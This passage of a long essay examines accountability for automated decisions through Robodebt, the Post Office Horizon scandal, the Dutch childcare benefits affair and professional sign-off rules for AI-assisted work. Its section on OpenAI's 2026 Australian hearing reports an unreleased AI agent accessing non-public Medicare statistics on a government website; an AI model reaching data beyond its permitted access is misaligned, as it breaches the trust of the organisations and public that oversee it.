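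*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of warnings for doctors who consulted ChatGPT's recommendations. Three of the six recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the 72 doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and a traffic light for each case based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The warnings evidently helped, but we can't tell whether the doctors thought harder when they saw a red light or just trusted the other models over ChatGPT. If they just trusted the other models, the warnings won't protect them when all the models make the same mistake.

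Evidence from real clinics is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial of a chatbot that helped prepare patients for seeing a specialist, compared the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help with the notes of those who did not. A classification program could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, so the doctors do not seem to have copied the chatbot's assessments. This is a good sign for their independence, but the researchers did not plant errors, so the trial gives little evidence of whether the doctors would have caught any.

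### What data-protection guidance asks for

European data-protection law places special restrictions on decisions based solely on automated processing. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid these restrictions by having an employee click "confirm". The guidelines, quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), say that "fabricating human involvement" does not exempt an organisation and that a person's oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The consultation acknowledges that nobody has yet fully defined what makes oversight meaningful.

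*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) describes the person who intervenes as someone with the competence and authority to change the output. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, also lists the necessary expertise as a condition in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025).

Sterz and colleagues ask for competence and authority, among other things, but an organisation can document both in a job description. Cigna's medical directors were qualified doctors whose signatures decided the claims. The Polish clerks had a button for refusing the computer's result, but they expected trouble from their supervisors if they used it. A regulator would learn more by asking how long reviewers spend on a case, how many approved decisions turn out to be wrong when someone independent decides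 them again, and what happened to the last few employees who overrode the system.

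## Who answered when automated systems failed

If no reviewer corrects an automated decision, the person it harms can still turn to an ombudsman, a parliament, a public inquiry or a professional body, all of which are forums in Bovens's sense. In Australia, Britain and the Netherlands, public bodies relied on computer output to accuse large numbers of people of owing or stealing money, and enough time has passed to see who answered for it. In October 2026 an AI company also had to answer to Australia's parliament, though its software had not decided anyone's case.

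### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover benefits from people who had supposedly been overpaid. Jones's opinion piece *Fearful and forceless* puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, claimed from 433,000 people. Entitlement depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records usually gave total earnings over a much longer period, often a whole year. The scheme spread that total evenly over the fortnights, a method called income averaging.

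Suppose a shop assistant earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13, truthfully reporting no earnings. The program averages her A$26,000 income over the whole year, so it counts A$1,000 of undeclared income in each benefit fortnight. Under a simplified version of the real rules, a fortnightly benefit of A$550 falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, so the program calculates that she was entitled to only A$100 a fortnight. It calculates a debt of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, when she owes nothing.

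Someone who worked all year for A$1,000 a fortnight and concealed it could have the same annual income as someone who worked only part of the year and reported it honestly. Officials could therefore use the annual figure to choose which cases to check, but not to determine who had cheated. Under Robodebt, the department left much of the checking to benefit recipients, who had to find payslips that were sometimes years old. If they couldn't, the department used their average fortnightly income for the year.

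Anyone could follow this arithmetic, so the scheme did not involve Matthias's responsibility gap. Some people also knew that the scheme was unlawful. Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the Royal Commission into it, reported in July 2023 that government lawyers had warned against averaging in 2014, before the cabinet approved it. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled against the government on Robodebt five times. According to The New Daily (2024), he told the Royal Commission that he lost his job at the tribunal afterwards. The department did not appeal, and it went on averaging other people's incomes. The tribunal had worked as a forum, but its rulings did not meet Kun's requirement that a judgement should lead to a change in the system.

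The scheme ended after the government conceded a case in the Federal Court in November 2019. Scott Morrison, then prime minister, apologised in parliament in 2020 for hurt or harm the scheme had caused. The government repaired most of the financial damage at taxpayers' expense. It refunded money, cancelled debts, and agreed to pay compensation of A$112 million in 2020 and a further A$475 million in 2025 to settle lawsuits.

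In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the conduct of government employees, announced that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times between them. Those still employed faced penalties such as reprimands, fines and demotions. The commission could not penalise people who had left, including Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, who had each headed the department that ran the scheme.

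Holmes had also referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed section of her report. The NACC at first refused to investigate because, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*, it did not expect to find significant new evidence and could neither punish anyone nor compensate the victims. Jones points out that the NACC's head had served in the Army Reserve with Campbell. The head delegated the decision, but an official inspector later criticised how he had handled the conflict of interest. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports that Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, then reconsidered the referrals and decided that all six deserved investigation.

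The results came out in March 2026. According to NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials of another department in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for the cabinet. Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme in 2017. *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (Chaney, 2026) identifies Withnell as a former general manager at the Department of Human Services and Wilson as a former deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services. Both findings concern misleading other officials about the scheme, not what the scheme did to people on benefits.

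Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout* reports that the NACC cleared the other four, including Campbell and Morrison. Yet the Public Service Commission had found that Campbell broke its code 12 times. These findings are compatible, since an official can repeatedly fail in her duties without being corrupt, but they show how much an acquittal depends on the question before the forum. Morrison had been the responsible minister when the cabinet approved the scheme. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* quotes him as saying that ministers "must be able to rely on the accuracy of the advice" from their departments. That is a fair excuse for a minister whose officials have misled him, but it also moves the responsibility that Weber assigned to political leaders back to civil servants, and most of the senior ones had left.

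The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. It said there was too little admissible evidence, because a criminal court could not use key admissions and statements from the investigation. A forum may learn more from people when their words cannot be used to convict them, much as NASA learns more from pilots when it removes their names. The public learns less from such testimony when the hearings are private, as these were. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* objects that New South Wales's anti-corruption commission has questioned politicians in public and that courts have still convicted them.

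The NACC also made no recommendations, on the grounds that the government had already improved its budget process and its dealings with the Ombudsman. Those reforms address the deception, but progress on automated decisions has been slower. In October 2025 the Australian Information Commissioner's office looked at the websites of 23 agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that only four disclosed that they did so, and none had published a policy on it. Someone who receives a wrong demand from one of the other 19 may not know to ask whether a computer made the decision.

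### Post Office Horizon

The British case involved software faults that outsiders could not see. Horizon is an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the state-owned Post Office. According to Computer Weekly, it handled sales at more than 18,000 branches from around 2000. It also calculated how much cash each branch should have. If a branch received £8,000 in cash and a fault made Horizon count the delivery four times, the system would expect £32,000. The branch would then seem to be £24,000 short although nothing was missing.

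Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, had to make up such shortfalls, and many used their savings. The Post Office also prosecuted many of them itself, for offences such as theft and false accounting. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. The shop assistant in the Robodebt example could at least prove her case with old payslips, but a subpostmaster had no equivalent document because the records that might have cleared her came from the same system that had reported the shortfall.

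Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, leads the statutory inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon system and can compel people to give evidence. He published the first volume of his report in July 2025. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system* reports that about 1,000 people were prosecuted, all but 50 to 60 were convicted, and some 236 went to prison. Fujitsu employees knew about bugs in Horizon and Post Office officials should have known, but managers "maintained a fiction" that its data was accurate. The Post Office apologised unreservedly the day the volume was published.

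Few individuals have faced consequences. Paula Vennells, the Post Office's chief executive from 2012 to 2019, lost her CBE in February 2024 and apologised when she gave evidence to the inquiry. *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* (Rowe, end of November 2026) reports that police have interviewed 12 of the 15 suspects they are concentrating on. They have 135 investigators, but their commander said earlier in the year that he would need 210 to get the files to prosecutors by late 2027 or early 2028.

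The lawyers who worked on the prosecutions or on the Post Office's defence of Horizon also answer to a professional body. By 2024 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which can bring disciplinary cases against solicitors in England and Wales, was investigating more than 20 solicitors and law firms. It said it would probably not act until the inquiry had heard the relevant evidence. The Fujitsu engineers who worked on Horizon did not need a professional licence that could be revoked. Proposals to register IT professionals would change this.

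A regulator is sensible to use an inquiry's evidence, but the delays add up. The police will set out their timetable only after reading the final report, which Williams had not published by the end of November 2026. Some of the events happened more than 20 years ago, so managers may have retired with their pensions and subpostmasters may have died before all the proceedings end.

### What Fujitsu owes

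In January 2024 Paul Patterson, then head of Fujitsu in Europe, told a parliamentary committee that the company had a "moral obligation" to contribute to compensation. The company also offered its "deepest apologies", according to The Independent's *Fujitsu vows to compensate victims of Post Office Horizon IT scandal*, and promised not to bid for government contracts during the inquiry unless the government asked it to. No court had ordered Fujitsu to do any of this, and it publicly accepted a responsibility beyond its legal liability, as many critics of automated decisions want companies to do.

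Fujitsu began talks with the British government about compensation for the Post Office scandal in March 2025, as The Japan Times' *Britain and Fujitsu to begin compensation talks over post office scandal* (2025) reported. A year later, MPs complained that the company was "yet to contribute a penny", according to LBC's *MPs criticise Fujitsu for not contributing ‘a penny’ to Post Office redress*. It had still paid nothing in July 2026. A Computer Weekly headline of 11 November, listed in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*, suggested that something would happen "very soon".

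Fujitsu earned £453 million from British government contracts in the year to April 2025, slightly more than the year before, according to City AM's *Fujitsu rakes in more public sector work after Post Office scandal*. Fujitsu says its pause on bidding does not cover extensions or new contracts with existing customers. LBC's *Fujitsu allowed to bid for Government contracts despite Horizon fallout* gives the example of a £61 million tax system, apparently a renewal.

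Fujitsu might reasonably want the inquiry to determine its share of the blame before it agrees to a final sum, but that doesn't explain why it has made no interim payment. James Arbuthnot, a member of the House of Lords who has campaigned for the subpostmasters for over 15 years, asked for one of £700 million in 2025. Patterson's statement was a commitment in the sense that Winograd took from Habermas, but it included no sum or date. So although MPs have pressed Fujitsu repeatedly, they cannot name a day on which it broke that commitment.

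Taxpayers have paid instead. According to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*, more than 14,000 people had received about £1,731 million by 30 September 2026, an average of roughly £120,000, and 87 percent of the claims received had been settled. This is a great improvement on the first settlement, in which more than 500 subpostmasters who had sued the Post Office in 2017 won £58 million and most of the money went on legal fees. The Post Office spent £100 million fighting them, according to Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu UK pays staff bonuses*.

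The compensation process has been hard on many of the victims. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) summarises a report by the same MPs, who found that even a fixed-sum offer took 143 days on average, against a target of 30. Cases that needed a full assessment took 450 days. Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, largely blames the Post Office's own approach, more than its lawyers, for making the process slow and adversarial. Janet Skinner, who was wrongly jailed in 2007, called the battle for compensation "the most difficult situation I have ever had to deal with".

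The Ministry of Justice also wrote to 174 people asking for details of convictions it might be able to quash, but they did not reply. Neil Hudgell, a lawyer for claimants, thinks many of them are too frightened to deal with official letters. An official who only had to follow the procedure could close those files with a clear conscience, but one committed to the result would wonder why people had ignored an offer to clear their names, and might send someone they trusted to visit them.

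In October 2026 the government announced independent reviews for subpostmasters who think their fixed offers were too low or who were refused an offer for lack of evidence. It has also started a voluntary restorative justice programme. These are sensible reforms, but they come more than 25 years after the first branches began to use Horizon.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, a computer helped choose whom officials would investigate, and harsh rules then caused most of the harm. The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare, and parents must pay part of the cost themselves. From 2013 the authority used a machine-learning system to give applications a risk score, and officials examined those with high scores. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The officials did not learn why an application had scored high.

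For years the authority applied an all-or-nothing rule. Suppose a mother received €10,000 for a year and had to pay €1,000 herself, but could prove only €900 of it. The authority would demand the whole €10,000 back, though only €100 was in doubt. If it also decided that she had acted with intent or gross negligence, it could refuse her a normal repayment plan. Tens of thousands of families got into debt this way, and some lost their homes.

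The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, and its judges later expressed regret. The National Ombudsman had criticised the authority's treatment of a group of parents in 2017, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions while journalists published what they found. A parliamentary committee then questioned ministers and officials in public. Its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, criticised the government, the tax authority, parliament itself and the judges. Because so many people and institutions were involved, the committee could assign blame accurately and still leave parents unsure who would answer to them.

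The whole Dutch cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. No other government in these cases accepted responsibility so visibly. But an election was due in March anyway, and all the ministers except Eric Wiebes, who left at once, stayed on as caretakers. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next government. Lodewijk Asscher, a former minister for social affairs, gave up the leadership of his party. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The data protection regulator, also part of the state, fined the tax authority €2.75 million for how it had used nationality.

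Compensating the parents has taken much longer than the cabinet's resignation. In December 2020 the government promised €30,000 to each affected parent, which let it help people before working out their exact losses. But it still had to decide who qualified and who had lost more. Nearly 70,000 parents had applied by 2025, and the government had recognised roughly 40,000 of them as victims. More than four years after the cabinet resigned, officials were still working through claims for further losses, because each parent's file had to be read and many were incomplete.

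### OpenAI's apology in Australia

The 2026 case is smaller and concerns how OpenAI responded to an incident involving an AI agent. On 18 June an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, on a government website. OpenAI said the agent had seen no personal health records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the company found out in August. It told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the incident, by emailing a publicly available address.

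Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. He began with an apology and said the company's response was "not good enough". When committee members asked why it had not contacted ministers directly, he said that people had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes this explanation, which does not attribute the mistake to anyone in particular. Sam Altman, who runs the company, had declined to appear.

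Kwon promised that OpenAI would in future notify those affected immediately, even if it did not yet understand what had happened. The company had already improved by the week before the hearing, when it told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. This change in conduct is more useful evidence than the apology. But OpenAI had a strong reason to be prompt that week, and its response to a less embarrassing incident, at a time of less public scrutiny, would be a better test.

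OpenAI had no obligation to report the breach. OpenAI and Anthropic, another AI company, told the committee that they could choose whether to report such incidents and would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to consider mandatory reporting, and announced a new regulator that can impose penalties. The police had not opened an investigation because no one had formally reported a crime. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences. The government published the recommendations but withheld the findings, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*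 (2026) notes, so Australians have OpenAI's explanation of its delay but not the government's.

### Explaining, punishing and repairing

| Case and forum | Who answered | Consequence | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt: Royal Commission | Ministers and officials, in public | Referrals to other bodies | Recommendations only |
| Robodebt: Public Service Commission | 12 current and former officials | Reprimands, fines and demotions, but only for those still employed | None; the government paid refunds and settlements |
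| Robodebt: NACC | Six people, in private | Two findings of corruption, no prosecution | None |
| Horizon: statutory inquiry | Managers and staff of the Post Office and Fujitsu | Public criticism; final report unpublished at the end of November 2026 | Recommendations; taxpayers have paid about £1.7 billion |
| Horizon: MPs' committee | Paul Patterson, for Fujitsu | Public criticism | Fujitsu had paid nothing by July 2026 |
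| Dutch benefits: parliamentary committee | Ministers and officials, in public | The cabinet resigned | €30,000 each, then slow individual assessments |
| OpenAI: parliamentary hearing | Jason Kwon, for the company | None expected | Faster notification of breaches |

No single forum in the table could explain a failure, punish those at fault and also compensate the victims. The NACC at first used this as a reason not to investigate. Dividing these tasks has some advantages, because witnesses might be more guarded before an inquiry that also set compensation, and victims should not have to wait for money until someone has settled who was to blame. But victims have to deal with one institution after another, and nobody is responsible for whether a particular family is all right at the end. This is close to Davies's accountability sink, except that here the people who listen want to know what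 happened.

The forums were best at getting explanations. They often learned more than the courts, which had convicted innocent subpostmasters in England and upheld the all-or-nothing rule in the Netherlands. But they were also late. The Royal Commission reported more than three years after Robodebt had ended, and the British government rushed to overturn convictions in January 2024 only after millions of people had watched a television drama about them. Forums that could have acted earlier either lacked the power to change the system, as Carney's tribunal did, or relied on information from the people they were checking, as the Australian Ombudsman did.

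That last weakness matters for the view that institutions should answer instead of individuals. Australia had an ombudsman, an appeals tribunal and rules on what a cabinet proposal must contain. Each of these safeguards could still fail if an official misled the people who relied on her or ignored their decisions. A better procedure might make deception harder, but it would still depend on officials telling the truth when a false answer would be more convenient.

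The three older cases also favour Nissenbaum's account over Matthias's. Robodebt used a division that anyone could check by hand, Horizon was ordinary accounting software, and the Dutch machine-learning system mattered less than a repayment rule written by people. In all three, someone knew enough to raise the alarm years before the authorities stopped. However, a public inquiry is more likely when there is somebody to accuse, and harms that no one could have foreseen may never get one, so these cases don't show that responsibility gaps are rare.

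These cases also cannot show that automation made people worse at answering for mistakes. Britain's infected blood scandal, in which hospitals gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products, involved no such software, and its victims waited decades for a full inquiry and compensation. Governments may be slow to admit expensive mistakes with or without computers. Computers did add scale, since no office could have calculated hundreds of thousands of debts from averaged income by hand. They also made wrong results look accurate, so honest people appeared to be lying.

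Some of those who warned of problems worked inside the organisations. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax authority, wrote in a memo that the authority had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and she had no power to pay anyone. In December 2024 she joined the government as the state secretary responsible for compensating the parents.

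## Professions that require a person to stand behind the work

The solicitors behind Horizon had licences they could lose, but the software engineers did not. A profession makes a person accountable for a result by admitting only people who have shown they are competent and requiring one of them to sign the work. The signer also has a duty to someone other than her employer, and a professional body can take away her licence if she neglects it. This duty matters most when it conflicts with what the employer wants. If a firm tells an engineer to approve a beam that is too weak, she can refuse, and the firm will have trouble replacing her because the next engineer would also be risking a licence.

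Researchers and volunteer programmers need no licence, but they also sign for their work.

| Field | What the person signs | Who relies on it besides her employer | What she can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Plans, with a personal seal | The public | Her licence |
| Medicine | Prescriptions and patient records | The patient | Her licence |
| Law | Documents filed in court | The court and the client | Money, and in serious cases her licence |
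| Research | The paper, as an author | Readers and other researchers | The paper and her reputation |
| Linux kernel | A "Signed-off-by" line | Other developers and users | The trust of those who accept code |

### The engineer's seal

In North Carolina, an engineer may seal a plan only if she was in "responsible charge" of the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers' *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* defines this as active involvement from conception to completion. She must make the engineering decisions herself or supervise the people who do. Reviewing drawings that others have finished is not enough. The insurance reviewer, who first sees a case after the system has recommended day 14, would fail this test even if she had an hour for the case and a working override button.

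NSPE's ethics board applied the definition to the case of "Engineer A", who turned to AI after the mentor who had always checked the engineer's writing retired. Engineer A used AI to draft a report on contaminated groundwater, and a second, unfamiliar AI tool to draw up changes to the site's infrastructure. Engineer A checked the report carefully against journal articles but only glanced through the plans. The client found that the plans had dimensions that did not line up and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

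The board accepted that the report was under Engineer A's direction and control, but objected to the missing citations and to uploading the client's information without permission. It called sealing the plans unethical. The client had caught the errors before anyone built anything, so Engineer A was at fault for how the work was done, regardless of the outcome.

The two halves of this ruling are hard to reconcile, because Engineer A also reviewed the report only after a machine had drafted it, which should not count as responsible charge under NSPE's own definition. The board answers by comparing AI to an intern. The engineer sets the constraints, challenges what comes back and accepts it only when she understands it. This can work for a report, where she can look up each fact. Zana Raybon, who directs Florida's engineering board, doubts that it always works. In *From the Executive Director*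 (Raybon, 2025), she asks whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" something an algorithm produced.

The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors sets a stricter test in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025). Before sealing work done with AI, an engineer should verify the data she gives it, follow the work as it develops, and keep records of inputs and outputs. She must also be able to answer questions about the decisions and reproduce the output without AI.

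Suppose an AI tool proposes a steel beam to span 8 metres of a school roof and carry 10 kilonewtons per metre. An engineer can calculate the bending moment in the middle of the beam by multiplying the load by the square of the span and dividing by eight, which gives 80 kilonewton-metres. If the steel can safely bear 165 newtons per square millimetre, the beam needs a section modulus (a measure of how well its shape resists bending) of about 485 cubic centimetres. If the proposed beam has only 300, she will know within minutes that it is too weak. The insurance reviewer has no formula for working out from a file how long a woman with a broken hip needs to stay, so the same test would require the reviewer to examine the patient or speak to someone who had.

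PEGNL, the engineering regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, accepts that nobody can fully inspect a large language model. Its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) tells engineers to make up for this with more human review. They must also test a tool on problems with known answers and find out where it fails. They cannot blame the software in a disciplinary hearing. PEGNL leaves legal liability to the courts. It holds members "fully responsible" for their results, but its complaints committee looks at how they checked those results. An engineer whose careful work fails for a reason nobody could foresee may therefore keep her licence.

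These rules are not equally binding. In 2025, the national council that sets American engineering exams adopted a statement on AI under which licensed engineers keep ultimate responsibility and must check AI outputs independently. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to its engineers in January 2026 and explained in an accompanying letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), that the state had not made the statement law.

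### Doctors, insurers and software that prescribes

American doctors answer to state medical boards. The Federation of State Medical Boards' *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) holds the physician "ultimately responsible" for her use of AI. If she follows its advice, she should be able to give a medical reason, even if the outcome is good. If she rejects the advice, she should record why. When the system is too complex for anyone to trace its reasoning, she must still offer a reasonable interpretation of how it reached its advice and explain why her decision met the standard of care. The explanation of her own decision is more useful to a patient, since she can only guess at how the system reached its advice. Under the New Mexico Medical Board's *AI Policy* (2025), a doctor who misuses AI may receive anything from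 a letter of concern to the loss of her licence.

California has extended the clinician requirement to insurers. SB 1120, enacted in September 2024, lets insurers use AI to review requests for care but requires a qualified professional to decide whether the care is medically necessary, as Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers* explains. Under the bill's text, California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), only a licensed clinician "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" may refuse or change a request on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers must also ensure that their tools follow clinical criteria, do not discriminate and can be audited, according to the summary in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024).

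This rule would probably not help the patient with the broken hip. Her payments stopped because her contract covered 14 days, and nobody judged that she no longer needed care. If the insurer replaced the limit with a learned system that estimated medical need, a clinician who understood hip fractures would have to make the decision. An insurer might therefore prefer the cruder limit, which needs no clinician. Where the competence requirement applies, it stops an insurer from handing rehabilitation cases to an eye specialist. But it sets no minimum time for a decision, and a competent doctor can sign denials in batches, as former employees said Cigna's doctors did. Arizona addressed this more directly in 2025 with a law that requires a medical director to review each denial individually.

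A later California bill, AB 1979, concerns hospitals and clinics. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) describes an April version that would have required a facility to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on a system's output, and that a licensed professional used independent judgement when approving one. Legislators amended the bill in July. According to the board, a facility would now have to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that the professional "retains the ability" to use her judgement. A hospital can more easily prove that she was able to use her judgement than that she used it, but such proof doesn't establish whether she thought about the case, as the April version required.

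Utah, by contrast, has an agreement with a company called Doctronic that lets AI renew prescriptions a doctor originally wrote. Patients answer questions online and pay $4 per renewal. The pilot covers 190 common medicines and excludes drugs for pain and ADHD, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the AI would act alone. However, KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) describes doctors reviewing the AI's decisions afterward in the later phase.

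Utah's medical licensing board says nobody consulted it about the state's pilot of AI prescription renewals. In April 2026 a majority of the board's members demanded that the state suspend the pilot, but the Department of Commerce refused, pointing out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. Doctors cannot keep their patients out of the pilot, because the state leaves that choice to the patient. Federal law does not allow AI to handle prescriptions, but the US drug regulator has signalled that it will not intervene, as the Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (July 2026).

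Doctronic has limited evidence that its AI can renew prescriptions as well as doctors do. It told the state that the AI had matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2 percent of 500 cases, but the company reviewed the cases itself, and they came from urgent care, not repeat prescriptions. Automated renewal may well help people who would otherwise run out of medicine. Doctronic also has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the standard of a physician, so patients it harms may be compensated. But medical boards can discipline only people, so if the AI renews a blood-pressure drug for a woman who has since become pregnant, and no doctor saw the request, the board has no one to discipline for the decision.

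In May 2026 the Federation of State Medical Boards set up a group to draft guidelines for AI that works with little or no supervision by a doctor, according to its announcement, *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026). The following month, the American Medical Association adopted policies that call for physician oversight wherever AI affects care or insurance coverage, as Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026) reports. The association represents doctors and has an interest in keeping their work.

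### Lawyers and invented citations

A lawyer who signs a document for an American federal court certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her claims. The rule is much older than language models, and judges have applied it without much difficulty to filings prepared with them.

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a New York federal judge decided in June 2023. A passenger was suing an airline over an injured knee. One of his lawyers asked ChatGPT for precedents, several of which it invented. A colleague signed the brief because the first lawyer was not admitted to practise in that court, and he did not check whether the cases existed. When the airline's lawyers could not find the cases, the two men at first stood by the citations. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their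 client and to the real judges whose names ChatGPT had put on the fake opinions. He accepted that lawyers may use AI, but objected that the signature had certified an inquiry nobody had made.

Some courts now state this duty explicitly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Florida has changed its rules to require that filings include verification that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate. Specialised software does not remove the need to check. *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools designed to draw on real documents still gave false information at rates of 17 to 33 percent. Newer tools may do better.

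Penalties are typically modest. In May 2026 a federal court in California fined a lawyer $1,000 for citing one invented case and required the lawyer to complete further training and send the court's order to the client and the bar, according to a database of such decisions kept by Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist.

Florida's rule suits fabricated citations, which are unusually easy to detect because anyone can look up a case and find that it does not exist. It is harder to notice that a lawyer has misunderstood a real case they cited, or has let a program choose a weak argument over a better one. The client may lose because of either mistake and never learn why.

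### Authors and programmers who sign for their work

After a few papers listed ChatGPT as an author, journals had to decide in early 2023 whether to allow it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, requires authors to accept accountability for the whole work. It tells journals not to list chatbots as authors, because a chatbot cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. A chatbot may have written more of the text than anyone else, but if a reader notices that 40 patients appear twice in a table, a person has to find the original records, work out what went wrong and correct or withdraw the paper.

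The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, adopted a similar rule. Everyone who submits code adds a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to certify that they have the right to contribute it. *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the kernel's documentation, forbids AI agents from adding this line and requires a human to review the code, sign and take full responsibility. The February 2026 version of the documentation also asked for an "Assisted-by" tag to show that AI had helped.

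The maintainers, who decide which code to accept, agreed on these principles at a meeting in 2025. Sasha Levin offered to write them down but did not promise to enforce them, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Enforcement would be difficult because nobody can reliably tell who wrote a short piece of code. However, maintainers can stop trusting someone whose patches keep failing, so developers who want their work accepted have reason to keep that trust.

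The sign-off has not protected maintainers from careless use of AI. A bug report doesn't need one, so people can send hundreds without vouching that they have checked any of them. Maintainers "waste too much time" on unverified reports, according to their rules, which now require an AI assistant that finds a bug to demonstrate it, write a fix and test the fix. The assistant must also state what it could not test and leave a person to decide whether to send anything.

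### Whether the people who build AI should need a licence

A doctor or an engineer may have to answer for a system built by people whom no professional body oversees. The philosopher John Ladd argued in the 1980s that computing needed a positive idea of responsibility, meaning a concern for what one's work may do to other people. Any number of people can have this responsibility in full. People usually think of responsibility negatively, as blame for a harm, and they tend to excuse the others once they have blamed one person.

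Donald Gotterbarn, a computer scientist, took up Ladd's idea in *Informatics and Professional Responsibility* (2001). He described a programmer whose software moved a heavy X-ray machine up and down a pole and stopped it accurately at every height in the specification. One day a technician told a patient to get off the table, then sent the machine down to table height. The patient had not heard, and the machine crushed him. Gotterbarn thought a professional should have asked who might be underneath. Like the manager who never thought of stairs, the programmer had solved only the immediate problem.

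Ladd and Gotterbarn disagreed about codes of professional ethics. Ladd thought they were a confusion, because nobody can settle a moral question by decree. Gotterbarn led the drafting of a code for software engineers, which the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society adopted at the end of the 1990s. The code puts the public interest first, but a programmer who ignores the code can keep working.

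Licensing would have required software engineers to stand behind their work, but the ACM opposed it. Texas had begun to license software engineers in 1998. The next year the ACM's council called licensing premature and doubted that it would make software more reliable. In 2000 the ACM withdrew from a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the committee's work was leading towards licences. Nancy Leveson, who had investigated the Therac-25 accidents, and John Knight also argued in an article against using the existing engineering licence. Much of the exam covered general engineering that programmers rarely use, so passing it would have been weak evidence that someone could write safe software.

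American examiners introduced a separate licensing exam for software engineers in 2013. Only 81 people took it before the examiners dropped it in 2019. Few employers required the licence, so programmers had little reason to get one. A voluntary licence also gives little support to a programmer who wants to refuse a job, because her employer can give it to someone unlicensed.

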